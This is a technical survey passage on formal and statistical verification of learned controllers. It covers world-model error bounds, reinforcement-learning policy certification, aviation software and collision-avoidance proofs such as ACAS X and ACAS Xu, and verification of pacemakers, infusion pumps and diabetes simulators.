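Conformal guarantees fail when new runs differ from the calibration runs, and the most likely cause is a change in policy. Suppose engineers calibrate a model on a robot that moves at 1 meter per second and get an error band of 0.12 meters for its predicted stopping distance. They then retrain the robot to move at 2 meters per second. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so if the model misjudges friction, its errors will be about four times as large. The 0.12-meter band would then miss most of the errors it used to cover.

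Engineers can collect new calibration runs after each policy change. But repeating this until a policy passes introduces selection bias, so the final calibration needs runs that were not used to choose the policy. Reweighting old runs can help if the new policy visits the same states at different frequencies, but it cannot provide data on model errors in states the old policy never reached. Engineers also need new calibration runs if the environment changes, for example from dry floors to wet ones.

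### Verifying a compressed model

A model with a finite number of states allows a stronger check, because a model checker can calculate the exact probability of reaching an unsafe state. Florent Delgrange and colleagues developed ways to compress a large environment into such a model. An encoder maps each real state to one of the model's latent states, and the policy chooses its actions based only on that latent state.

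The compression is exact if it is a bisimulation, meaning that states in the same group have the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving to each group. In practice it is only approximate. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021) shows that if the model's average errors in predicting the reward and the next latent state are small, real states and their compressed versions behave alike on average. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023) trains the model to reduce these errors and converts a policy trained by any method into one that acts on latent states. Engineers can then verify that policy in the compressed model and use the error bounds to apply the result to the real environment. *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2024) trains a separate policy and compressed model for each room of a larger environment,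 with statistical guarantees for each.

These bounds become harder to apply when the policy changes. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, bound the gap between a new policy's expected reward in the model and in the real environment, using data from the old policy:

gap ≤ T (ℓ_R/γ + K ℓ_P) / (1/D − γ)

T is the average episode length, ℓ_R and ℓ_P are the average errors in the predicted rewards and transitions, and K measures how strongly the expected reward depends on the latent state. D is the largest factor by which the new policy raises the probability of any action, and it must be less than 1/γ. With γ = 0.99, an action's probability can therefore rise from 10% under the old policy to at most about 10.1% under the new one.

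The theorem concerns reward, but the same reasoning should apply to a cost. With costs of at most 1 per step, episodes of 1,000 steps, a finite latent model and D = 1.005, the formula multiplies the transition error by about 40 million. The discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if the transition error is below about 1/400,000.

Delgrange and colleagues use a maze to show the problem that the restriction on the policy addresses. An agent reaches one of two similar squares. Moving right is equally good in both, but moving up brings a large reward in one and a large penalty in the other. While the policy always moves right, an encoder can merge the two squares without making its predictions worse. A standard agent did merge them, so it could not learn to move up in only one. DeepSPI, an algorithm based on the theorem, kept them apart and earned about 8, compared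 with 4.8 for the standard agent. Merging the squares is dangerous for verification because no proof in the compressed model can distinguish the safe one from the unsafe one.

DeepSPI also outperformed a standard algorithm on a set of 57 Atari games. A variant that trained its policy on imagined rollouts had a lower median score than the standard algorithms. None of these tests measured a safety cost.

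In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) writes that current estimates of compression error are conservative and often assume that the data distribution stays fixed. In one example, a delivery robot trained mainly in a warehouse's main corridor discovers a shortcut, which the model predicts is safe because its data contain no forklifts there. Delgrange proposes that the verifier should mark such routes as uncertified and update its error estimates as new data arrive, but the paper is a research agenda and doesn't test this proposal.

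*Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (November 2026) proves that a certain training objective produces a true bisimulation, even when each latent action lasts several steps. The proof assumes that the networks are expressive enough and that training reaches the best possible value of the objective. Engineers can't normally tell whether training has reached that value, so the theorem doesn't give an error bound for a particular trained network.

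### Ranges of probabilities and weights

Some methods verify a policy against a range of models instead of a single one. They resemble pessimistic training, except that the policy is fixed.

An interval Markov decision process replaces each transition probability with a range that the data support. Suppose a robot passes through a doorway ten times per episode, and its log shows that it hit the frame in 2 of 200 crossings. The estimated rate of 1% gives about a 10% chance of a collision per episode. But the 95% confidence interval is about 0.1% to 3.6%, and a verifier has to use the upper end, which gives a chance of about 30%. A larger log would narrow the interval.

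The intervals for all states and actions must hold at once, which makes each one wider. Continuous states also require a grid, and dividing each of seven variables into ten parts again gives ten million cells. States in the same cell must behave alike.

Certified Bayesian neural networks apply a similar idea to the weights of a dynamics model. Training produces a probability distribution over the weights, and the verifier searches for regions of weights where the robot stays safe under every network's predictions. If it finds three non-overlapping regions with probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.10, the robot's probability of being safe under that distribution is at least 0.95. This bound depends on the prior and the training data, so it may not account for hazards missing from both.

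### Ruling out false models while the machine runs

Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, start from several candidate models, each with a controller and a computer-checked proof that the controller is safe in that model. At each step, the agent may take only actions that are safe in all the remaining candidates. After each action, it discards any candidate that the observed result contradicts.

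Suppose a car travels at 20 meters per second and its brakes should slow it by 8 meters per second every second, but the true rate may be 100%, 75% or 50% of that. The three candidates give stopping distances of 25, 33 and 50 meters, so the car must at first stay at least 50 meters from any obstacle. It then brakes gently and slows at 75% of the expected rate, which rules out the other two candidates and allows it to approach to 33 meters. One version of the algorithm favors actions that help rule out candidates, as long as those actions are safe under every remaining candidate.

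The theorem guarantees that the agent never enters an unsafe state if one of the candidates is accurate. This assumption is much weaker than requiring a single accurate model, but it fails under conditions that the designers left out of the candidate set. If the car drives onto ice after ruling out the 50% candidate, its distance of 33 meters is too short. If the ice contradicts every remaining candidate, the published algorithm allows all actions, because no model remains for ruling any out. A practical version would need an emergency response for that case.

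In a simulated cruise-control task, the method had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, while an earlier method had 204. The braking error stayed constant during each episode, so the test did not include a sudden change such as driving onto ice. The dynamics described the relative position and speed of two cars. Fulton and Platzer translated the safety checks into Python by hand, a step their proofs do not cover.

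### Estimating cost without a dynamics model

Off-policy evaluation estimates the cost of a new policy from logged episodes of an old one. It needs no dynamics model, so model error can't affect it. Instead, it reweights each episode according to how much more or less likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions:

C(π) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ Cᵢ, where wᵢ = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ)/π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

Here Cᵢ is the cost of episode i, and its weight wᵢ multiplies the ratios of action probabilities over all its steps.

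Suppose a robot makes one important choice per episode, between a shortcut with an average cost of 40 and a longer route with an average cost of 10. The old policy took the shortcut in 100 of 1,000 episodes, for an average cost of 13. The new policy would take it 40% of the time. Each logged shortcut therefore gets a weight of 4 and each longer route a weight of 0.67, and the estimated cost is

(100 × 4 × 40 + 900 × 0.67 × 10)/1,000 ≈ 22

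This estimate is below a limit of 25, but its margin of error is wide. If an episode's cost is at most 100, its weighted cost can be as high as 400, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% upper bound of about 37.5. Reducing the margin to 3, so that the policy would pass, takes about 27,000 episodes.

Long episodes are much harder to evaluate because the ratios multiply. If the new policy makes the recorded action 10% more likely at each of 100 steps, the episode's weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000. The old policy must also have sometimes taken every action the new one might take, and engineers need to know how likely it was to take each one. A log from a policy that always braked gently cannot show what would have happened under hard braking. Off-policy evaluation is therefore most useful for short episodes and small changes to a policy that already chose its actions partly at random.

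Engineers who can run the new policy can also do without a dynamics model. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, use sampled runs to fit a barrier certificate, a function that separates states treated as safe from the rest. They label whole runs as safe or unsafe, so the label, like a cost limit, can depend on a total or an average, such as average speed. They fit a strict certificate and a looser one, then continue training the policy from states that count as safe only under the looser one. Their guarantee assumes that runs sampled during training represent those in deployment. They call this assumption trivial, but it is the one most likely to fail when a robot moves to a new building.

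### What scales

| Method | Largest example | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| VELM | 7 state variables | Whole task, if the error band holds everywhere |
| ReCORS | 72 observed variables | At most 83% of runs, with the published settings |
| Fulton and Platzer's candidate models | Position and speed of two cars | Every run, if one candidate is accurate |
| DeepSPI | Atari game images | Average reward of policies very close to the old one |

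The methods with stronger guarantees have handled smaller systems. DeepSPI learns from images, but its theorem guarantees little about a policy that has changed substantially. None of these methods has certified a cost limit for a robot that learns from camera images and acts for 1,000 steps.

### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes extending this approach to advanced AI systems in general. In the proposal, a world model describes how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification in the world model. The certificate can be a proof or a bound on the probability of harm.

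Critics mainly doubt the world model. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. He also argues that people and living cells are too complex to model and measure in the detail a strong guarantee would require. The specification is also a problem because nobody has a complete formal definition of harm.

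Supporters reply that a world model can be cautious instead of exact by allowing for a range of outcomes, as VELM's error bands do. They also suggest starting with narrow tasks, using AI to help write models and proofs that people can check, and switching to a safe fallback when observations contradict the model. The fallback is a convincing answer for errors that appear gradually, such as brake wear, but less convincing if an accident is the first sign of the error.

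Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched a £59 million program, Safeguarded AI, to develop these components. The technical work is still at an early stage. Delgrange's plan for world models that agents can verify as they learn appeared in 2026 in a conference track for speculative ideas. Its unsolved problems include producing error estimates that stay valid as the policy changes.

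## How aircraft systems are formally verified

Aviation regulators approved software whose failure could destroy an airliner long before anyone trained a policy in a learned dynamics model. The evidence they use to assess this software also depends on models, such as models of how an aircraft climbs or how quickly a pilot reacts. But engineers write most of these models as equations with stated limits instead of learning them from logged data.

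### Failure rates that testing cannot confirm

For large airplanes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ties the permitted frequency of a failure to its consequences. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives rough limits on the average probability per flight hour for each class of failure. Each class also has a matching software level, which determines how rigorous the development process must be.

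| Class of failure | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |

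A constrained Markov decision process usually adds all unsafe events into one total, so a policy can offset a serious event by avoiding many small ones. The FAA rules this out by setting a separate limit for each severity class. It also requires that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe. It doesn't accept a calculated probability by itself, so manufacturers must also justify the assumptions and data behind it.

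By the rule for trials without a failure, engineers would need three billion flight hours to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a billion per hour. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

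They also examine three shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the falling failure rate. For one experimental program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Another is to write several versions of the program separately and let them vote, but this only works if the versions fail independently, which Butler and Finelli argue nobody can show at such low failure rates. (An ensemble of world models trained on the same data has the same problem.)

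The third shortcut is to test faster than real time, as rollouts do. A world model running 1,000 times faster than real time on each of 10,000 processors could simulate ten billion hours in about six weeks. The difficulty is then showing that the model is accurate enough. At ten inputs per second, Butler and Finelli's system is allowed to fail on only about three inputs in 10¹⁵, and engineers can't measure a transition error that small from any log.

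### Requirements traced to code

Because complex systems have too many states to test exhaustively, the FAA accepts development assurance instead. This means controlling how engineers build the software, with more rigor where a failure would do more harm. For software, the accepted standard is DO-178C, which the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognizes as one way to comply with its rules. Brown, Delseny and colleagues, in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, describe the process as it stood in the previous version, DO-178B:

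1. Engineers turn the system's needs into high-level requirements, such as "warn the pilot when another aircraft is on a collision course."
2. They refine these into low-level requirements, detailed enough to program from, and a software architecture.
3. They write source code that meets the low-level requirements.
4. They compile the code and load it onto the aircraft's computer.

At each step, reviewers check that they can trace every requirement to something in the next step, and everything in the next step back to a requirement. Engineers then write tests for each requirement and measure which code the tests run. If the tests never run some of the code, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code has no purpose.

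A neural network breaks this chain at step 3. If a line of code compares two altitudes, engineers can trace it to a requirement, but they can't say which requirement a particular weight in a network serves.

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, allows mathematical proof to replace some reviews and tests. According to Brown and colleagues, who wrote while the supplement was still a draft, an analysis qualifies only if it is sound, meaning that it never declares a property true when it may be false. Sampled rollouts wouldn't qualify, because they can miss a fault. Proof is particularly useful for requirements that contain "always" or "never," which a finite set of tests generally can't establish.

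Engineers must check every assumption about the system behind the proof and show that the formal statement is at least as strict as the requirement in ordinary language. If they prove a property of the source code, they must also show that the compiled program preserves it. Even then, a proof can't reveal a missing requirement, and engineers must still test the compiled program. The FAA doesn't allow developers to use a supplement without the main standard.

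Cofer and Miller's *DO-333 Case Studies* applies theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to a flight guidance system with two channels. Abstract interpretation analyzes a simplified version of a program that covers all the program's possible behavior. The examples produce evidence for particular certification objectives, and the report doesn't present them as a complete certification.

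### The proof for ACAS X

Code can meet all its requirements and still let two aircraft collide if the requirements allow it. Proving that aircraft stay apart therefore requires modeling both their motion and the software. Researchers took this approach with ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that the FAA developed to give pilots vertical advisories such as "climb." ACAS X resembles a trained policy because its developers computed its decision table by optimizing over a probabilistic model of encounters.

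Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues checked it with a different model, a hybrid system, which combines discrete decisions with continuous motion. Their basic equations are

r′ = −r_v,  h′ = −v,  v′ = a

where a prime denotes the rate of change. The horizontal distance r shrinks at a constant closing speed r_v. The intruder's height above the pilot's own aircraft is h, and v is the aircraft's vertical speed relative to the intruder. The intruder's own vertical speed is constant. The pilot chooses the acceleration a, which must be at least a quarter of gravity in the advised direction until the aircraft reaches the advised vertical speed. A collision means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

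Suppose two aircraft are level at the same altitude, 8,500 feet apart and closing at 800 feet per second. They will be within 500 feet horizontally in ten seconds. The system advises a climb at 25 feet per second. A pilot who responds immediately reaches that speed in about three seconds and is 211 feet above the intruder after ten seconds, which is safe. A pilot who takes five seconds to respond has gained only 86 feet by then, which counts as a collision. Whether the advisory is safe depends on the pilot's reaction time, so the proof has to state the reaction time it assumes.

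*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates the safety theorem, which in slightly simplified notation is

(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol

L is the condition that the current advisory will keep the aircraft apart from now on without any further advisory. The expression in square brackets describes a loop. In each cycle, the system either issues a new advisory, which must satisfy L, or keeps the old one. The pilot then chooses an acceleration and the aircraft move. The star means the loop can repeat any number of times, and the brackets mean "after every possible run." If L and some simple initial conditions hold at the start, there is never a collision.

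The proof works because L stays true as time passes. An advisory that is safe for the whole future is still safe ten seconds later. Each new advisory must also satisfy L, so the same argument applies to it. The proof does not need to track a set of states from step to step, which avoids the widening that affects reachable sets for neural networks.

The first version of L requires the computed positions to be far enough apart at every future time. Checking infinitely many moments is impractical for a large table, so Jeannin and colleagues derived an explicit formula that a computer can evaluate directly. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* shows that, given a proof relating the two versions, the safety theorem carries over to the explicit formula with little extra work.

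Jeannin and colleagues compared the formula with an ACAS X table and found cases where the table's advisory fell outside the safe region. These advisories don't always lead to a collision, because ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advice later, which L doesn't account for. The researchers therefore also defined a wider region in which a later advisory can still keep the aircraft apart. The comparison gave the developers specific encounters to examine before the system entered service.

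The least convincing assumption is that the intruder flies predictably, since its pilot may turn or receive an advisory too. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) relaxes this assumption by treating the encounter as a game between two independent players. It proves that, under certain conditions, the pilot of the other aircraft can always maneuver to avoid a collision, whatever the intruder does within stated limits.

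### From one decision to a whole encounter: ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. It can advise turns as well as climbs and descents, but an early prototype advised only turns. The prototype's decision table took up about two gigabytes, too large for some aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate it. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. It uses the distance, directions and speeds of the two aircraft to choose among five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

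*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a method for proving properties of neural networks with ReLU neurons and tested it on the 45 networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. A ReLU neuron outputs max(0, x), so it either passes its input through or outputs zero. Once every neuron is assigned one of these two cases, the network reduces to linear constraints that the simplex algorithm can solve. But a network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases. Reluplex therefore allows temporary violations of the max(0, x) rule, repairs them one at a time, and considers a neuron's two cases separately only when repairs don't work.

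To prove a property, an analyst uses a solver to search for an input that violates it. The solver either finds one or shows that none exists. Reluplex proved that most of the networks never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, straight ahead and flying toward the aircraft. It could handle networks about ten times as large as earlier methods could.

This is a proof about one decision. It doesn't show where the aircraft will be after 70 decisions, each of which changes the next input. Bak and Tran analyzed the networks together with the aircraft's motion in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022). They made assumptions in the system's favor, namely perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that flies straight. The method works backward:

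1. Start from all the states in which the aircraft have collided.
2. Find the states one step earlier from which the networks' advice leads there. To keep their number finite, round each state to a grid before passing it to a network.
3. Repeat. If every backward path dies out, no encounter leads to a collision in the rounded system.
4. If a path reaches the beginning of an encounter, run the original networks from there without rounding. If they avoid the collision, use a finer grid and try again.

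The search found encounters in which the original networks also led to collisions. In one that Bak and Tran trace second by second, the intruder approaches from almost directly behind.

| Seconds until vertical separation is lost | Distance in feet | Advisory |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4,208 | Weak right |
| 12 | 3,367 | Weak right |
| 8 | 2,532 | Weak right |
| 7 | 2,306 | Strong right |
| 5 | 1,787 | Strong right |

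In the last row, the intruder is behind and to the right, the aircraft is turning right, and the distance between them is shrinking by about 270 feet per second. At that rate, they will be about 400 feet apart when they reach the same altitude. The switch to a strong turn happens when a different network takes over, seven seconds before the loss of vertical separation.

The failure is more convincing because the collision happened even with perfect sensors and instant turns, so it can't be blamed on bad equipment. A proof of safety that relied on these favorable assumptions would have been weaker. The result applies to compressed networks from an early prototype, not to the collision avoidance systems now in service. It still shows that a proof about single decisions does little to establish that a policy meets a cost limit, which depends on everything that happens in an episode.

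### A taxiing controller tested on generated images

In the ACAS cases, the software receives a handful of numbers about the two aircraft. A controller with a camera is harder to verify because nobody has an equation for what the camera will see. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz and colleagues studied a controller that uses a neural network to steer a taxiing aircraft from pictures of the runway. The aircraft's state is two numbers, its distance from the center line and its heading angle, but even a heavily reduced picture contains 128 numbers.

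Katz and colleagues trained a network to generate a picture from the aircraft's state and two extra numbers that represent other variation in the scene. Joining this generator to the controller's network produces one network with four inputs and two outputs, which are estimates of the aircraft's distance from the center line and its heading angle. A simple formula turns these estimates into a steering command. Using existing tools that compute reachable sets for the combined network and the aircraft's equations of motion, they proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it toward the center.

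That guarantee covers every picture the generator can produce for the permitted inputs, but not a real picture it can't produce, such as one with a snow-covered center line if the training images contained no snow. The images in this study came from a flight simulator, so even a perfect generator would have reproduced the simulator's runway rather than a real one.

The proof also required several simplifications, which *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) describes. Katz and colleagues reduced 200 × 360 color images to 8 × 16 grayscale images. They also trained a smaller network to imitate the original image generator, which the verification tool couldn't easily handle. The proof therefore applies to the smaller network, which approximates a generator that itself approximates a simulated camera.

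Katz and colleagues measured how well the generator covered the available images. But even with high coverage, the chance of encountering an image the generator can't reproduce can become large over a whole journey. If the generator can reproduce 99.9% of camera images, the controller uses one image per second, and the missing images occur independently, a 200-second taxi has an 18% chance of including at least one image outside the proof. One such image may do no harm, but the proof can't rule out harm.

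Later work has mostly improved the calculation of reachable sets. *Scalable Surrogate Verification* combines the generator, controller and aircraft motion over several steps into one large network. The verifier then tracks how quantities depend on each other, so it overestimates the reachable sets less. The results are more accurate for the same generator, but the generated images are no more realistic. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) states that no established method can mathematically model the range of images a real system might encounter.

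Conformal prediction could provide a statistical version of the missing bound. Engineers would record real taxi runs, measure how far each camera image lies from the closest image the generator can produce, and verify the controller for all images within that distance. This might be feasible for 8 × 16 gray images. The guarantee would hold only for runways and weather like those in the recordings, and a large distance might include so many unrealistic images that the proof fails.

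### Standards for machine learning in 2026

Manufacturers do not yet have an aviation standard for certifying a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The closest is a joint document from the engineering association SAE International (as ARP6983) and its European counterpart in aviation, EUROCAE (as ED-324). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target publication date of December 31, 2026.

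The first issue of the standard will cover only supervised learning that is complete before the system enters service, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation based on a draft. It will also exclude software above level C, so it can't support a function whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. The committee leaves reinforcement learning to a second issue. EUROCAE's analysis of what the standard would need to cover reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

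In June 2026, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) released a proposed third issue of its concept paper on AI. It adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation," in which a human may supervise remotely or not be present at all. The consultation draft was open for comment until August 12. A separate proposal from November 2025 would turn the agency's general principles into detailed specifications. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, that proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA plans to extend it to reinforcement learning later.

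In a September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA also sets out a principle for AI tools that would apply naturally to world models. A tool may not need approval if someone independently verifies everything it produces, but it should meet a standard that matches the risk if a safety decision relies on unverified output. Under this principle, a world model that only suggests scenarios for real tests may not need approval. If its rollouts replace those tests, the model itself should meet such a standard, and its developers would have to show how accurate it is.

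The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes between AI that stops learning before deployment and AI that continues to learn in service. The FAA expects existing regulations to be adequate for the first kind, but considers current software guidance inadequate because engineers can't trace a network's weights to requirements. Each retrained version needs its own safety assurance. For AI that learns in service, nobody can approve every version in advance, so the assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. The FAA treats this as a research topic that may require new regulations, continuous monitoring or repeated certification.

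SOOPER, which keeps training on a real machine with a fallback policy, belongs to that second kind. A policy that trains in a world model and then stays fixed is of the first kind, but it would still fall outside the first issue of ED-324 because it was trained with reinforcement learning.

US work on detailed rules seems to be at an earlier stage. As of September 28, 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts on any subject. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a 2021–2024 project, recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. The methods it assesses include run-time assurance, which monitors a system in operation, much as a shield does.

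### Do aircraft proofs also depend on a model?

The ACAS X theorem is proved for a model consisting of three equations and a set of assumptions. A proof in a world model can be just as correct, so the comparison depends on the evidence for each model.

| | ACAS X proof | Taxiing proof | World-model rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the model | Laws of motion and assumed pilot behavior | Laws of motion and a learned image generator | A network trained on logged runs |
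| Treatment of model error | Stated limits that engineers can check separately | Coverage measured on sample images, with no bound on the rest | Usually an estimate from similar data, or none |
| What the check covers | Every encounter within the assumptions | Every image the generator can produce | The sampled runs |
| Who checks | Researchers with a separate model and a theorem prover | Researchers who trained the generator | Usually the team that trained the policy |

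The laws of motion are the easiest part of the model to defend. The distance between two aircraft changes at their closing speed, even in encounters missing from the data. The uncertainty is in a few separate quantities, such as how hard an aircraft accelerates after an advisory. Engineers can measure that acceleration, and the proof covers every value above the stated minimum. A world model's transition error isn't confined to a few such quantities, and engineers usually can't tell from the training data whether it will raise or lower the predicted cost.

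Assumptions about people have much weaker support. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend, although their collision avoidance system had told them to climb. A proof that assumes crews comply with the system doesn't cover that case. The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. Instead, it asks manufacturers to show that a pilot can reasonably be expected to notice a warning and respond in time, with simulator or flight tests where specialists' judgment isn't enough. This evidence supports the assumption but doesn't put a numerical bound on how often it fails.

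Separating design from checking is another advantage. ACAS X's developers optimized its table in one model and Jeannin and colleagues checked it in another, so an advisory that scored well because of a flaw in the first model would have no special advantage in the second. A manufacturer seeking approval must also let the FAA inspect its supporting data. Testing a policy in the world model used to train it provides no comparable check.

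The aircraft taxiing controller has a proof, but it shares a weakness with world models. When part of a model is learned, a proof is only as good as the evidence for that part. A ground robot can have a well-supported proof if the proof concerns something simple enough, such as stopping distance. Suppose a delivery robot travels at 1 meter per second, starts braking within 0.2 seconds and then slows by at least 2 meters per second every second. It stops within 0.45 meters, covering up to 0.20 meters before braking and 0.25 while braking. A shield that brakes whenever an obstacle comes within that distance relies on the braking delay and the deceleration, which engineers can measure in brake tests regardless of how the policy was trained. It also relies on the sensor detecting the obstacle, and the sensor may fail to detect a glass door.

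## How medical devices are verified and simulated

Pacemakers and insulin pumps act on the patient's body, which no equation describes as reliably as the laws of motion describe an aircraft. Engineers can avoid this problem if they can prove that the device is safe however the body behaves. When safety depends on how the body responds, as with insulin, they need a model of the patient and evidence that the model is accurate enough.

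### A pacemaker checked against every possible heartbeat

A dual-chamber pacemaker has one lead in an upper chamber of the heart, the atrium, and one in a lower chamber, the ventricle. It senses natural beats and sends an electrical pulse when one is late. Jiang, Pajic and colleagues built a formal model of such a device in *Modeling and Verification of a Dual Chamber Implantable Pacemaker*, using technical descriptions from the manufacturer Boston Scientific. They modeled each of the pacemaker's five timers as a timed automaton, which is a state machine with clocks. One timer, for example, starts at each atrial beat and triggers a pulse in the ventricle if no natural beat occurs there within 150 milliseconds.

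The heart model is deliberately simple, with one automaton per chamber that produces the next beat after any wait between a minimum and a maximum. With a minimum of zero and no maximum, the model covers every possible sequence of beats, including many that no real heart could produce. UPPAAL, a model checker for timed automata, verified that ventricular beats are never more than 1,000 milliseconds apart, which keeps the heart rate at 60 beats per minute or more. It also verified that the pacemaker never paces the ventricle within 400 milliseconds of the last ventricular beat, so it cannot drive the heart faster than 150 beats per minute.

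Such a proof needs no evidence that real hearts behave like the model, because UPPAAL checked every sequence of beats a real heart could produce. However, the proof covers only one typical setting of the timers, since checking every combination was infeasible. A pulse also counts as a beat in the proof whether or not the heart muscle responds, so a loose lead could still leave the patient's heart beating dangerously slowly.

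Jiang and colleagues then added a feature found in modern pacemakers. A pacemaker that follows abnormally fast atrial beats will drive the ventricles too fast, so the feature temporarily switches it to a mode in which it stops following them. Adding this feature violated the lower rate limit. When the pacemaker switches back, it times the next ventricular pulse from the latest atrial beat instead of the last ventricular one. If that atrial beat comes 999 milliseconds after the last ventricular beat, the pulse comes at 1,149 milliseconds instead of 1,000.

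The pacemaker could also fail to switch in the first place. To filter out noise, it ignores atrial signals for 50 milliseconds after each ventricular beat. If the atria beat every 200 milliseconds and one beat falls in that window, the pacemaker measures a single interval of 400 milliseconds, which it counts as slow. If this happens often enough, the pacemaker never detects the fast rhythm.

A third problem is a loop between the heart and the pacemaker. In some hearts, the signal from a ventricular beat travels backward to the atrium. The pacemaker treats it as a natural atrial beat and paces the ventricle again, which can drive a healthy heart at up to 150 beats per minute. To show that the pacemaker caused the fast heart rate, the researchers had to restrict the model to hearts that beat slowly by themselves. The atrial beats in that model did not depend on the ventricle, so the loop could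 not occur until the researchers added a conduction path between the chambers. They then confirmed that a standard remedy ends the loop, although they had to simplify the manufacturer's rule for detecting it.

Covering every input is therefore enough to prove a limit on what the pacemaker does, but a requirement that depends on the heart's reaction needs a model of that reaction. In a follow-up paper, *Closed-loop Verification of Medical Devices with Model Abstraction and Refinement*, Jiang and colleagues say the biggest challenge is making the model detailed enough to express the physiology and general enough to cover all possible inputs. A world model is usually less general. If backward conduction never occurred in its training data, its rollouts would probably never contain the loop.

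### Infusion pumps and the limits of a dose rule

Infusion pumps deliver drugs into a patient's body at a controlled rate. According to a poster from the University of Pennsylvania (2012), manufacturers recalled these pumps 87 times from 2005 through 2009 to fix safety problems. Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) responded with the Generic Infusion Pump project. The University of Pennsylvania says the project aims to identify the hazards common to all such pumps, their causes and ways to control them, independently of any particular hardware.

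One result is a reference model of a pump for patient-controlled analgesia, which gives an extra dose of painkiller when the patient presses a button. The FDA also supplied a set of generic safety requirements. *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software* translates the reference model into timed automata and uses UPPAAL to check it against those requirements. Even if the reference model is safe, a manufacturer's pump may not behave like it, so Arney, Jetley and colleagues (2009) planned to generate tests from their generic models and run them on real pumps.

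This work considers the patient mainly in the hazard analysis, which also covers the user, the drug infusion set and the surroundings, according to *Toward the model based development of a GPCA reference implementation* (2011). A requirement on the pump's own actions needs no model of how the body responds to the drug. For example, the pump might have to refuse a second extra dose within ten minutes of the first. A model checker can prove that the pump obeys this rule by letting the patient press the button at any moment, just as the heart model allows a beat at any moment.

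The proof doesn't show that the permitted dose is safe. A dose that relieves one patient's pain may dangerously slow another's breathing, so a clinician still has to choose the limit. If separate software enforces the maximum dose, engineers could verify it in the same way for a learned policy, regardless of how the policy was trained.

### Virtual patients in place of animals

The right amount of insulin depends on the patient's current blood glucose, recent meals and sensitivity to insulin, so setting a maximum dose is not enough to make it safe. Too much insulin causes hypoglycemia, or low blood glucose, which can lead to unconsciousness and death, while too little leaves glucose high, which usually does its damage more slowly. Testing an insulin controller in simulation therefore requires a model of the patient's response.

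The type 1 diabetes simulator developed at the universities of Virginia and Padova is the closest precedent in a regulated field for trusting simulated runs. Its equations describe how glucose and insulin move through the body. Each virtual patient has its own values for quantities such as insulin sensitivity and how fast the stomach empties. The developers drew these values at random from a joint distribution so that the values vary together as they do in real people. The 2008 version had 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children.

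The simulator also imitates the errors of particular glucose sensors and how particular pumps deliver insulin. To validate it, the developers compared virtual patients with real ones after meals. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Dalla Man and Cobelli, 2009) reports that the simulator adequately represented the glucose fluctuations seen in such tests.

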